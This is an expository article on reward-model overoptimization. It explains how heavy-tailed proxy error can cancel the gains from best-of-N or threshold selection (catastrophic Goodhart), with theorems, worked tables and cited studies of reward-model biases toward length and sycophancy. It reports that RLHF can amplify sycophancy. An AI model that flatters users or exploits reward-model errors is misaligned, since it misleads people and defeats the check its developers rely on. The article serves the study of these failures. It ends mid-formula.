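# Heavy-tailed reward-model error and the limits of averaging proxies

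## Scores that equal true value plus error

A reward model is a model trained to score an AI system's outputs, and developers use the score as a stand-in for how good an output is. Some train the system to produce outputs that score higher, and others have it produce many outputs and keep the one with the top score. No reward model is exact, so an output can score well because it is good or because error inflates its score. How much true quality developers gain by optimizing the score harder, and whether that gain can disappear, depif on how often very large errors occur and whether they go together with good outputs, bad outputs or neither.

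### Reward models and their errors

People compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and developers usually train the reward model to predict the pick. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists summarization, question-answering and general assistance among the tasks for which developers have trained language models using reward-model scores. In the usual formula, given in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

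A reward model's score always contains some error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, attribute this to too little data and human biases, among other causes. Proxies outside computing also contain error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the example of citation counts, which institutions use as a proxy for the much vaguer quality of being a good scientist. Good work attracts citations, but so does work in a crowded field, so two scientists of equal merit can have very different totals.

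The best-known reward-model error for language models concerns length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer answers are more common among the preferred ones in the training data. A reward model can therefore learn to use length as a substitute for quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. It compared a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct one of similar length, and then with the same correct answer padded to nearly 480 words. An older reward model did no better than chance at the normal lengths but often scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

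The same tests also found errors unrelated to length. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model otherwise ranked correctly, the model favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this bias toward agreement to the people who supply the comparisons (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model built on human preferences). If raters favor answers that agree with them, the learned score favors agreement too. The bias is therefore present before optimization, which can amplify it.

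### The model

The simplest mathematical account therefore starts before any optimization. Take the unoptimized model, which the literature calls the base policy, and draw one of its possible outputs at random. Let V be the output's true value, meaning how good it really is by the standard people care about. Let U be its proxy score, the number the reward model returns. The error X is the difference between them, so that

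U = V + X.

The optimizer has access to U but not to V. Even if the reward model is deterministic, V and X vary because the output varies.

One can define X as U − V for any score, so the model's only substantive claims are its assumptions about X. A common one is that X is independent of V, which means that knowing how good an output is gives no information about how badly the reward model misjudges it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay that works through this model, concedes that treating X as a separate quantity may be artificial, since values and scores might more naturally come in pairs. An error that is the same for every output doesn't change their ranking, so one can set the averages of V and X to zero. An expected true value of zero then means "no better than the base policy".

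The theory mostly uses two simple models of optimization pressure, the strength with which people push for a high score. In threshold selection, one keeps only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds some level t and studies how their average true value, E[V | U > t], changes as t grows. Kwa and colleagues suggest this could describe an agent that picks at random among the actions it finds acceptable. In best-of-N, which is also used in practice, one draws N outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues used values of N as high as 60,000.

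The two models are similar. On average, a fraction 1/(N + 1) of the base policy's outputs would score above the best of N draws, so best-of-100 selects from roughly the top 1% of scores, and raising N has much the same effect as raising t. The match is loose, since the best of 100 draws falls in the top 1% about 63% of the time. Both models only select among outputs that the base policy already produces, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far its outputs have moved from the base policy's.

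### Light and heavy tails

The right tail of X, the probability P(X > x) that the error exceeds some large number x, matters most because selection favors high scores. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, call a distribution light-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is finite for at least one positive λ, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every positive λ. Equivalently, a distribution is light-tailed if some decreasing exponential curve stays above its tail, and heavy-tailed if none does. Normal distributions and all distributions with an upper bound are light-tailed. The Weibull family, with tail P(X > x) = e^(−x^k), includes both types. Its tail falls about as fast as a normal one at k = 2, is exactly exponential at k = 1, the borderline light-tailed case, and is heavy at any k below 1.

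Power laws are the most common heavy tails in this subject. Their tail probability P(X > x) is proportional to x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The mean of X^k is finite only for k below a, so a power law has infinite variance if a is at or below 2, and no finite mean if a is at or below 1. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable is normal, has a less extreme heavy tail, and all its moments are finite.

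The practical difference is how much rarer a value becomes when it doubles. The table compares a normal and an exponential distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a pure power law with a = 3.

| Doubling | Normal | Exponential | Power law, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 2 to 4 | 718 times rarer | 7.4 times rarer | 8 times rarer |
| from 3 to 6 | 1.4 million times rarer | 20 times rarer | 8 times rarer |
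| from 5 to 10 | 38 quadrillion times rarer | 148 times rarer | 8 times rarer |

For the power law the factor is 2^a at every level, while for the normal and the exponential it keeps growing. Near the center the distributions can be hard to tell apart (going from 2 to 4, the exponential and the power law almost tie), and they separate only in the region that strong optimization reaches. The same pattern appears when the threshold rises by 1. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1% of normal draws that exceed 4 standard deviations also exceed 5. For the exponential that share is 37%, and it is still 37% from 40 to 41. For the power law it is 51% from 4 to 5 and 93% from 40 to 41, so when the threshold is already very high, errors are almost as likely to exceed a slightly higher one.

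Theorems about heavy tails usually require a slightly stronger property. A distribution of positive quantities is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂ from it, the ratio of P(X₁ + X₂ > x) to P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. The probability that at least one of two draws exceeds a large x is already about 2 × P(X > x), so the condition means that the sum hardly ever gets that large unless one draw does so alone. Foss and colleagues call this the principle of a single big jump and illustrate it with the Weibull family. Suppose two independent draws add up to 25. With k = 2 the two tend to be about equal. With k = 1 every split is equally likely, and with k = 0.5 one draw tends to supply nearly the whole total. A proxy score is itself a sum of two terms, V and X, which is why the property matters here. Practically every heavy-tailed distribution in applied use has it. (In the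 study of light-tailed distributions the word "subexponential" has an almost opposite meaning, a tail that falls at least exponentially fast.)

No real reward model can have strictly heavy-tailed error, because a language model with a limited context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

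### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

The general worry about optimizing a proxy is called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes four mechanisms that fit that description. In the extremal form, optimization leads to unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. In the causal form, the two were correlated but the proxy didn't produce the goal, as when somebody carries an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial form, other agents manipulate the proxy. The regressional form arises whenever the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, because selecting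 for a high score also selects for noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get better players than a coach who picks at random, but they will be less good than their height suggested.

The U = V + X model with independent error has the regressional form, which is the starting point for the mathematics of heavy-tailed error. Its precursor in decision analysis is the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even when every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favors overestimated alternatives. EA Forum's *Optimizer’s curse* quotes the paper's worked example, in which three alternatives all have a true value of zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The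 highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 such alternatives, the average would be about 2.04.

Nobody in that example is worse off for having chosen, since every option was worth zero. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the general point that the decision may be perfectly good and the mistake is taking the winning estimate at face value. Smith and Winkler therefore propose a Bayesian correction that shrinks the estimates toward what one would have expected beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this removes the predictable disappointment but does not necessarily lead to a better choice, because the proxy contains no new information.

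So true value can keep rising even when there is a gap between it and the score. A more serious problem occurs when the true value of the selected outputs levels off or falls while their scores climb, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. In the limiting case, called catastrophic Goodhart, the score grows without bound and expected true value falls back to the level of the base policy.

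### Ensembles

One obvious response is to use more than one reward model. An ensemble is a set of J reward models, or of language models acting as judges, whose scores developers combine, most simply by averaging. Each member j gives the output a score U_j = V + X_j, with the same V and an error of its own. The average score is then V plus the average of the J errors. (Reward models trained separately can use different scales, so developers have to bring the scores onto a common one before an average makes sense.)

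In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) describe averaging as a natural defense, since it can stop an output from winning when only one reward model overrates it. If one model out of five overrates an answer by 10 points and the others judge it correctly, the average overrates it by only 2. But if all five were trained on data in which longer answers won, and each overrates a long answer by 10 points, the average also overrates it by 10. This shared error can be large when reward models come from related data, architectures and preference labels.

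### The disputed questions

Researchers disagree about what decides the outcome of optimizing such a score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think it depends mainly on the tail of the error, as do Kwa and colleagues. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds it implausible to assume that the error is independent of true value. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, the reviewer argues, but they would no longer do so in a world with far more lifeless replicas than people, and that kind of failure does not resemble independent noise. Researchers also disagree about whether averaging reward models cures the problem or only dilutes the errors that each model makes alone. It is also unsettled whether real reward models have heavy-tailed or light-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues found the ones they tested consistent with light-tailed error, but warned that future ones might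 not be.

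## The case that more optimization keeps helping when errors are light-tailed

Suppose a reward model makes large errors, but the errors are independent of output quality and their probability falls very fast as they get larger. The optimistic position is that developers can then select on the model's score as hard as they like. The score will overstate how good the selected outputs are, but their true value will keep rising as selection gets stronger. This is a theorem under certain assumptions about the tail, and the simplest case is the normal distribution.

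### Normal errors

Let V and X be independent and normal, each with mean zero. Write k for the ratio Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), and consider V − kU, the part of true value that is left after subtracting a fixed multiple of the score. Its covariance with U is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so this remainder averages zero at every score, and therefore

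E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If value and error both have variance 1, an output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 points are error. An output that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4. If the error variance is 4 instead, the expected true value drops from half the score to one fifth of it. The output that scores 8 then has an expected true value of 1.6, which is still higher than the 0.8 for the output that scores 4.

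The same formula gives the result of best-of-N, because the winner's expected true value is k times its expected score.

| N | Score, Var(X) = 1 | True value, Var(X) = 1 | Score, Var(X) = 4 | True value, Var(X) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.61 | 1.72 |

Selecting with a perfect score would have found outputs worth 1.54, 2.51, 3.24 and 3.85. Selecting with the noisy scores achieves 71% and 45% of those values at every N, so a poor reward model reduces the possible gain by a fixed proportion. These percentages are the correlations between U and V. The gain from each tenfold increase in N shrinks, as it would with a perfect score, because the best of N normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N).

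Gao and colleagues state the formula for arbitrary means, as a regressional identity:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The result is exact when both V and X are normal. They also prove an approximate version for a normal V and an error that stays within a small distance δ of its mean, with a correction that becomes negligible relative to Var(X) as δ shrinks. They interpret this to mean that optimization pressure divides between value and noise in proportion to their variances. If this were the only effect, true value would rise whenever the score does, so they attribute the declines in their own experiments to a different kind of noise or a different mechanism.

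### Errors lighter than any exponential

The result doesn't depend on the exact normal shape. We can see why by plotting each output as a point, with its true value V on one axis and its error X on the other, and drawing contours of equal probability density. For independent normals, the contours are ellipses. All outputs with score u lie on the line V + X = u, and the likeliest is where the line touches the innermost contour it reaches. Because the contours bulge outward, the score at that point comes partly from value and partly from error. With unit variances and a score of 8, a split of 4 and 4 is about 9 million times likelier than a value of 0 with an error of 8. As u grows, the touching point moves outward along both axes, so value grows along with error.

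Kwa and colleagues turn this picture into a general theorem. Let X be independent of V, and let its tail satisfy

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Then for any V that has a finite mean and no upper bound, E[V | U > t] grows without limit as t increases. This holds whether V has a light or a heavy tail, and for any error variance.

The proof compares outputs whose true value is below some level c with outputs whose true value is above c + 1. An output in the first group passes the threshold t only if its error exceeds t − c, while an output in the second group passes whenever its error exceeds t − c − 1. When errors are light-tailed, that extra point becomes ever less likely as t rises. With standard normal error, only 1 in 40,000 of the errors above 10 also exceed 11. Outputs better than c + 1 may be extremely rare in the base policy, but their share is fixed and positive, and their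 advantage in passing the threshold grows without bound, so it eventually outweighs their rarity. At a high enough threshold, nearly all the selected outputs therefore have a true value of at least c. The few worse ones can't lower the average much, because selection also favors the better outputs among them. Since this holds for any c, the average true value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

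The tail condition is slightly stronger than "lighter than any exponential" because it also rules out tails that fall in widely spaced jumps. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an essay with an earlier version of the proof, notes that E[V | U > t] may have no limit for such tails. Suppose the error can take only certain values, with ever wider gaps between them. When t is just below one of those values, an output with that error passes even if its true value is ordinary. When t is well above it, only outputs with a high true value pass, until t approaches the next possible error and ordinary outputs pass again. The average can therefore keep rising and falling even if the probabilities of large errors shrink faster than any exponential.

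The same essay proves, without any assumption about tails, that selecting on the score is never worse on average than picking at random if error is independent of value V. For any fixed error x, an output passes the threshold t exactly when V > t − x, and the average of V above a cutoff is never lower than its overall average. Since this holds for every x, it also holds for the mixture of all of them. The same argument applies to best-of-N, where the cutoff is the best score among the other draws.

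In reinforcement learning, developers often train the policy to maximize E[U] − β × (KL divergence from the base policy), where a smaller β means more optimization pressure. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for this setting. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper bound, the expected true value of the best policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The best policy multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which is e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V, so the best policy at a given β has the same expected true value as it would with an error-free reward model. If V and X are normal, that value is Var(V)/β. This derivation requires the average of e^(U/β) to be finite. For an exponential error of rate 1, the average is infinite when β is 1 or less, so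 the argument works at every β only if the tails of both V and X are lighter than any exponential.

### The exponential borderline

A smaller example shows what happens at that borderline. Let every output be either good (V = 1) or bad (V = 0), with equal chance. A good output passes the threshold t if its error exceeds t − 1 and a bad one if its error exceeds t, so

P(V = 1 | U > t) = P(X > t − 1) / (P(X > t − 1) + P(X > t)).

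The table compares a standard normal error with an exponential error of rate 1, for which P(X > x) = e^(−x). (The exponential error averages 1 instead of 0, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

| Threshold t | Share of good outputs, normal error | Share of good outputs, exponential error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
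| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 |

With normal error, the share of good outputs approaches 1 as the threshold t rises. With exponential error, it reaches e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, at t = 1 and stays there. An exponential tail falls by the same factor over every unit, so at any higher threshold a good output is e times as likely to pass as a bad one. Raising t from 1 to 10 cuts the fraction of outputs kept from 68% to about 1 in 12,000 without changing the share of good ones, which remains well above the base policy's 0.50.

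If value and error have exponential tails with the same rate, the contours of their joint density are straight lines, so every split of a high score between value and error is equally likely. Because light-tailed distributions include the exponential, light tails are not quite enough for the optimistic conclusion.

Doubling the standard deviation of the normal error delays the gain but doesn't cap it. The share of good outputs still reaches 0.79 at t = 5 and 0.92 at t = 10, and it passes 0.99 by t = 20. Doubling the scale of the exponential error lowers the plateau from 0.73 to 0.62. A more accurate reward model, with an exponential error a third as large as in the table, would have a plateau of 0.95.

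### When true value has a maximum

Kwa and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the good-or-bad example, because V can't exceed 1. Many real tasks are also good-or-bad, such as writing a program that either passes its tests or fails them. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect of best-of-N for any V with lower and upper limits when the error is independent of V.

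Their answer depends on how steeply the logarithm of the error's probability density falls. Call this the slope, and let λ be the number it approaches for very large errors. For a normal error the slope at x is x/Var(X), which increases without bound. For an exponential error it equals the rate everywhere. As N grows, the expected true value of the winner tends to

E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)],

which is the base policy's average after reweighting each output by e^(λV). If λ is infinite, as with normal error, only the best outputs keep any weight, and best-of-N approaches the highest possible true value. If λ is a positive constant, the limit is a plateau strictly between the base policy's average and the maximum. This covers exponential errors and their two-sided version, the Laplace distribution, as well as the logistic distribution, which looks nearly normal in the middle. For a V of 0 or 1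 with equal chance and λ = 1, the formula gives the 0.73 of the table. If λ is zero, which happens with heavy tails, the weights are all equal and the gain disappears.

Gui and colleagues explain the result by comparing two ways an output could get the same high score. It could be good with a moderate error, or bad with an error one point larger. The slope measures how much less likely the larger error is. In the example with normal error, the log-odds that the output is good are 4.5 at a score of 5, which is a probability of 0.989. With exponential error, the log-odds are 1 at every score above 1.

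Expected V could still dip before reaching its limit, so Gui and colleagues also prove a result for every N. If the error density is log-concave, meaning the slope of its negative logarithm never decreases, then a higher score is never weaker evidence of a good output. The expected V of the output that best-of-N selects therefore never declines as N grows, whatever the distribution of V. Normal, exponential, Laplace and logistic errors all qualify. No weaker condition on the error density guarantees, for every V, that its expected value given the score never falls as the score rises. For any density that isn't log-concave, there is a V with just two possible values whose expected value falls over some range of scores.

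Light-tailed errors can lack this property. Suppose the error is standard normal for 99% of outputs, but the other 1% have a feature, unrelated to quality, that the reward model overrates by about 10 points. This error is still lighter-tailed than any exponential. In the good-or-bad example, the share of good outputs rises to 0.84 at t = 2, then falls to 0.50 at t = 7, where nearly everything that passes has the overrated feature. It recovers to 0.87 at t = 12 and 0.99 at t = 15, once the threshold is high enough to separate good from bad among the overrated outputs. A developer who stopped at t = 7 would see no benefit from selection, even though the theorem about the limit is correct. The guarantee of steady improvement therefore depends on log-concavity, which is a stricter condition than a light tail.

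The gains also come much faster under exponential error than under normal error. In the good-or-bad example with exponential error, the winner of best-of-N is good with probability 0.50 for one draw, 0.66 for two, 0.72 for four and 0.731 for eight, and each further draw cuts the remaining distance to the plateau by a factor of about 3. Under normal error, the chance that the winner is bad goes to zero, but more slowly than any power of 1/N. Raising the share of good outputs from 0.87 to 0.99 then requires keeping about 1 in 63,000 outputs instead of 9%. Gui and colleagues therefore advise pursuing these late gains only when sampling takes little compute.

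Simulations match the theory. Gui and colleagues drew V uniformly from a fixed range and tried six levels of correlation between score and true value, from 0.5 to 0.95, with N up to 512. With normal error, true value rose all the way to N = 512 at all six levels, and with Laplace error they found no statistically supported decline. In Kwa and colleagues' simulation with normal error, true value rose throughout as N went from 1 to 65,536, whether V was normal or heavy-tailed. Both simulations drew errors independently of true value, so they don't show whether real reward models satisfy the theory's assumptions. Independence matters as much as the tail, since even normal error can cancel the gain if its spread depends on true value.

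### Correlation among the top scorers

When value and error are both normal, narrowing the selection to higher-scoring outputs keeps raising their average true value, despite a result that looks like a counterexample. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, even in this case, the correlation between U and V among the highest-scoring outputs goes to zero as the selection narrows. They call this a weak Goodhart's law when the correlation is near zero and a strong one when it is negative. The figures below show the rise in average true value when V and X each have a variance of 1.

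| Outputs selected | Correlation of U and V among them | Their average true value |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.71 | 0 |
| top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| top 0.01% | 0.22 | 2.80 |
| top 0.0001% | 0.19 | 3.50 |

The correlation falls because the selected scores get closer together. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 across all outputs but only 0.44 within the top 1%. The uncertainty about true value at a given score still has a standard deviation of 0.71, so it accounts for most of the differences in true value within the selected group. The correlation measures how well the score ranks the selected outputs against each other, not how good they are.

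The decline is also extremely slow. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula for the top fraction p is approximately the standard deviation of the value V divided by that of the error X, times 1/√(2 ln(1/p)). They conclude that the score remains a good guide while p is above roughly e^(−Var(V)/(2 Var(X))). If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the value's, this threshold is about 2 in 10²².

Their other light-tailed case has V uniform between 0 and 1 and an exponential error. Once the threshold reaches 1, the correlation among the selected outputs is exactly zero, and their average true value stays constant as the threshold rises. That average is 0.58 when the error's rate is 1 and 0.90 when it is 10, compared with 0.50 for the base policy. The 0.58 and 0.90 also follow from Gui and colleagues' formula for the plateau.

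So the correlation vanishes both when true value keeps rising forever and when it has stopped rising. The slope of expected true value against the score distinguishes the two cases. With normal errors of the same variance as V, each extra point of score adds half a point of expected true value at every level, however narrow the selection. With exponential error and a bounded V, the slope is zero beyond the plateau.

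## The case that heavy-tailed error cancels the gain

Heavy-tailed error can cancel the entire gain from selection. Selecting harder raises the true value of the selected outputs at first, but past some point their true value falls while their scores keep rising, until they are on average no better than random draws from the base policy.

### The good-or-bad example with a power-law error

Let every output again be good (V = 1) or bad (V = 0) with equal chance, but give the error a power-law tail with a = 3, so that P(X > x) = x^(−3) for every x of at least 1. (No error is smaller than 1 and the average error is 1.5, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

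| Threshold t | Outputs that pass | Their average score | Share of good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 56% | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1 in 85 | 7.2 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 1 in 7,400 | 29.7 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1 in 985,000 | 149.7 | 0.51 |

A threshold of 2 works well because all the good outputs pass it and only one in eight bad outputs does. At thresholds of 2 or more, the odds that a selected output is good are (t/(t − 1))³ to 1, which is 8 to 1 at t = 2, about 2 to 1 at t = 5 and 1.03 to 1 at t = 100. A good output can pass with an error one point smaller than a bad output needs, but this advantage hardly matters at t = 100, because 97% of the errors that exceed 99 also exceed 100. A developer who watched only the average score of selected outputs would see it rise from 2.6 at t = 2 to 150 at t = 100, and would miss the drop in the share of good outputs from 0.89 to 0.51.

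A more accurate reward model has the same problem at high enough scores. If every error were a tenth as large, the share of good outputs would peak at 0.999 when t = 1.1, but from t = 2 upward it would match the table exactly. Shrinking a power-law error makes all large errors rarer by the same factor, here 1,000, so the odds between good and bad outputs at those scores stay the same. The better model helps because far fewer outputs reach those scores.

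### The theorem

Kwa and colleagues prove that the return to the baseline is general. Their theorem, which first appeared in May 2023 in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, has four conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor, meaning that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Then E[V | U > t] tends to E[V] as t grows, which is catastrophic Goodhart under threshold selection.

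The third condition covers power laws, the lognormal distribution and Weibull errors with k below 1. X doesn't need a finite variance or even a finite mean. Every light-tailed V, including any V with an upper bound, meets the fourth condition, so it excludes only cases where true value is itself heavy-tailed. The proof also assumes for convenience that V has a probability density, though the essay describes this assumption as probably unnecessary. The good-or-bad example has no density and behaves the same way.

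None of the four conditions limits the size of the error or requires a minimum correlation between score and true value. So a score can predict true value very well over the whole range that people have checked and still satisfy all four.

Kwa and colleagues show that the failure is not specific to KL divergence by proving related results for threshold selection and for training with a KL penalty.

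### One extreme part instead of two moderate ones

When value and error are normally distributed, both contribute to a high score, but when they have heavy tails, one of them usually contributes nearly all of it. For example, if V and X both have power-law tails with a = 3 and an output scores 100, a split of 98 and 2 is about 26,000 times more likely than a split of 50 and 50.

When value V is plotted against error X, the contours now bend inward, so the most likely points on the line V + X = 100 lie near its ends. If value and error have the same heavy tail, a very high score is due almost entirely to one of them, with equal probability for each. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the high score is nearly always due to error. When a huge error alone lifts an output over the threshold, the threshold doesn't constrain the output's true value, so that value has the same distribution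 as in the base policy.

An output can pass a moderate threshold without an extreme error. True value therefore rises under light selection and falls under heavier selection in the worked example from *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, as the table above shows.

### The four regions of the proof

An output with true value V = v passes with probability P(X > t − v). The proof compares this with P(X > t), the probability for an output with V = 0, and divides the possible values of V at −h, h and t − h. The number h grows with t, but slowly enough that P(X > t − h) / P(X > t) tends to 1. For the tail x^(−3), h = √t grows slowly enough. At t = 10,000, h is 100, and an output worth 100 is only 3% more likely to pass than an output worth 0.

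Very bad outputs, those with V below −h, become rare as h grows because V has a finite mean. They also pass less often than ordinary outputs, so their contribution to the average goes to zero.

The ordinary outputs lie between −h and h, and in the limit they make up nearly all of the base policy's distribution. The tail of X is so flat over this range that they all pass at nearly the same rate. Selection therefore leaves their distribution almost unchanged, and they contribute all of E[V].

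An output with V between h and t − h needs an error above h to pass. The single-big-jump principle makes this combination of two moderately large parts rare. But such an output could still be worth nearly t, so these cases could affect the average even if they become rare relative to P(X > t). The proof shows that their probability shrinks faster than P(X > t)/t, which removes their effect on the average.

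Outputs with value above t − h need little help from error to pass. Their value is about t or more, so they add roughly t × P(V > t) / P(X > t) to the average. The fourth condition requires more than a linear factor so that this contribution goes to zero.

A fixed advantage in true value, which counts for more and more when error is light-tailed, thus becomes worthless when error is subexponential.

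### When true value is heavy-tailed too

True value can also have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true reward is profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. As a first approximation, whichever of V and X has the heavier tail accounts for the rise in score. If V is subexponential, X has a finite mean, and V's tail is heavier than X's by more than a linear factor, the theorem holds with V and X swapped. The expected error of the selected outputs then returns to its ordinary level, and almost all of the rise in score is true value.

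El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the case in which both tails are power laws. Write a for the error's tail exponent, as before, and b for the tail exponent of V. Their formulas give three outcomes as the threshold t rises:

| Tail exponents | Expected true value of the selected outputs |
|---|---|
| b less than a (V heavier) | grows in proportion to t |
| b between a and a + 1 (X slightly heavier) | grows in proportion to t^(1 − (b − a)) |
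| b greater than a + 1 (X much heavier) | returns to the base policy's average |

So the linear factor in Kwa and colleagues' theorem does more than simplify the proof. For power laws, their fourth condition holds exactly when b > a + 1.

In the middle row, the average true value grows even though nearly all the selected outputs are ordinary ones with a huge error. For example, suppose the error X and true value V satisfy P(X > x) = x^(−3) and P(V > v) = v^(−3.5), both starting at 1, so that the base policy's average true value is 1.4. At t = 100, about one selected output in eleven scores high because of its true value, and the average true value is roughly 14. At t = 10,000, the proportion falls to one in a hundred, but the average rises to roughly 140 because those rare outputs are so valuable. A developer who keeps a single output would usually get an ordinary one.

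The scale of the two tails can matter as well as their shape. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a case where V and X have tails of the same heavy shape, but V's has half the scale, and selection yields no true value in the limit. This holds for a tail such as e^(−√x), because halving the scale makes a value above t rarer by a factor that grows without bound. It does not hold for a power law with tail exponent a, where the factor is always 2^a. With a = 3, true value would still account for one in nine of the highest scores, and its average would keep rising as selection increased.

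A heavy-tailed V can also postpone the decline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed a case with a = 2.5 and b = 6, in which the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the value's. The decline began only when selection reached about the top 1 in 4 million.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies this to using human ratings to select AI-written plans for alignment research. If plan quality is light-tailed, the raters' errors must not be heavy-tailed, and if it is heavy-tailed, the errors must not have a much heavier tail. Since nobody knows whether plan quality is light-tailed or heavy-tailed, the essay recommends aiming for evaluators with light-tailed errors.

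### Negative correlation among the top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a power-law error can also produce their strong Goodhart's law, a negative correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. They take V to be uniform between 0 and 1 and the error to have finite variance (a above 2). The correlation among the top fraction p of outputs is then negative for small p and shrinks toward zero in proportion to p^(1/a).

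This happens because power-law errors that exceed some large x average x + x/(a − 1), so the average overshoot is proportional to x. A bad output needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so it overshoots by more on average. In the good-or-bad example at t = 100, the bad outputs that pass have an average score of 150 and the good ones 149.5. Among the selected outputs, a higher score is therefore weak evidence of a worse output.

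They also prove how strong the effect can be when the error is very small compared with true value. At a threshold equal to the highest possible V plus the smallest possible error, the correlation tends to −1/(a − 1) or to −√((a − 2)/(2(a − 1))), whichever is closer to zero. For a near 3, that is about −1/2. Yet their formulas give this selected group an average true value close to the maximum of 1. The negative correlation means that the highest scorers are worse than the rest of an excellent group, so it is a reason not to select further.

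When V also has a power-law tail, the correlation by their theorem tends to 1 if b is less than a, and is negative and tends to zero if b is greater than a. The claim about the negative sign needs correcting, because their argument for it works only if b is greater than a + 1. Between a and a + 1, their formula gives a positive correlation, which fits the growing true value in the middle row of the table.

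El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the results for bounded V. They suggest that selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value and the expression equals the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the value's. Under this rule, the smallest safe selection is the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

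The rule ignores constants that make a large difference. If V is uniform between 0 and 1, the error has a = 3 and the overall correlation is 0.9, the top 49% of outputs have an average true value of 0.74. The average rises to 0.89 for the top 12%, then falls to 0.77 for the top 1% and 0.57 for the top 0.01%. Only a selection tighter than about the top 0.7% does worse than the top 49%. The rule correctly implies that a high correlation doesn't make extreme selection safe, but in this example it would stop selection far too early.

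### How many draws are too many

When V is bounded and the error is an independent power law, best-of-N has a finite best N. In this case, the formula Gui and colleagues derived for very large N gives the base policy's average. If some N does better than a random draw, every sufficiently large N does worse than that N, so the best N must be among the finitely many smaller values.

They also derive how fast the gain disappears. For an error with tail exponent a, the winner's expected true value exceeds the base policy's average by approximately

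(a + 1) × Γ(1 + 1/a) × Var(V) / s,

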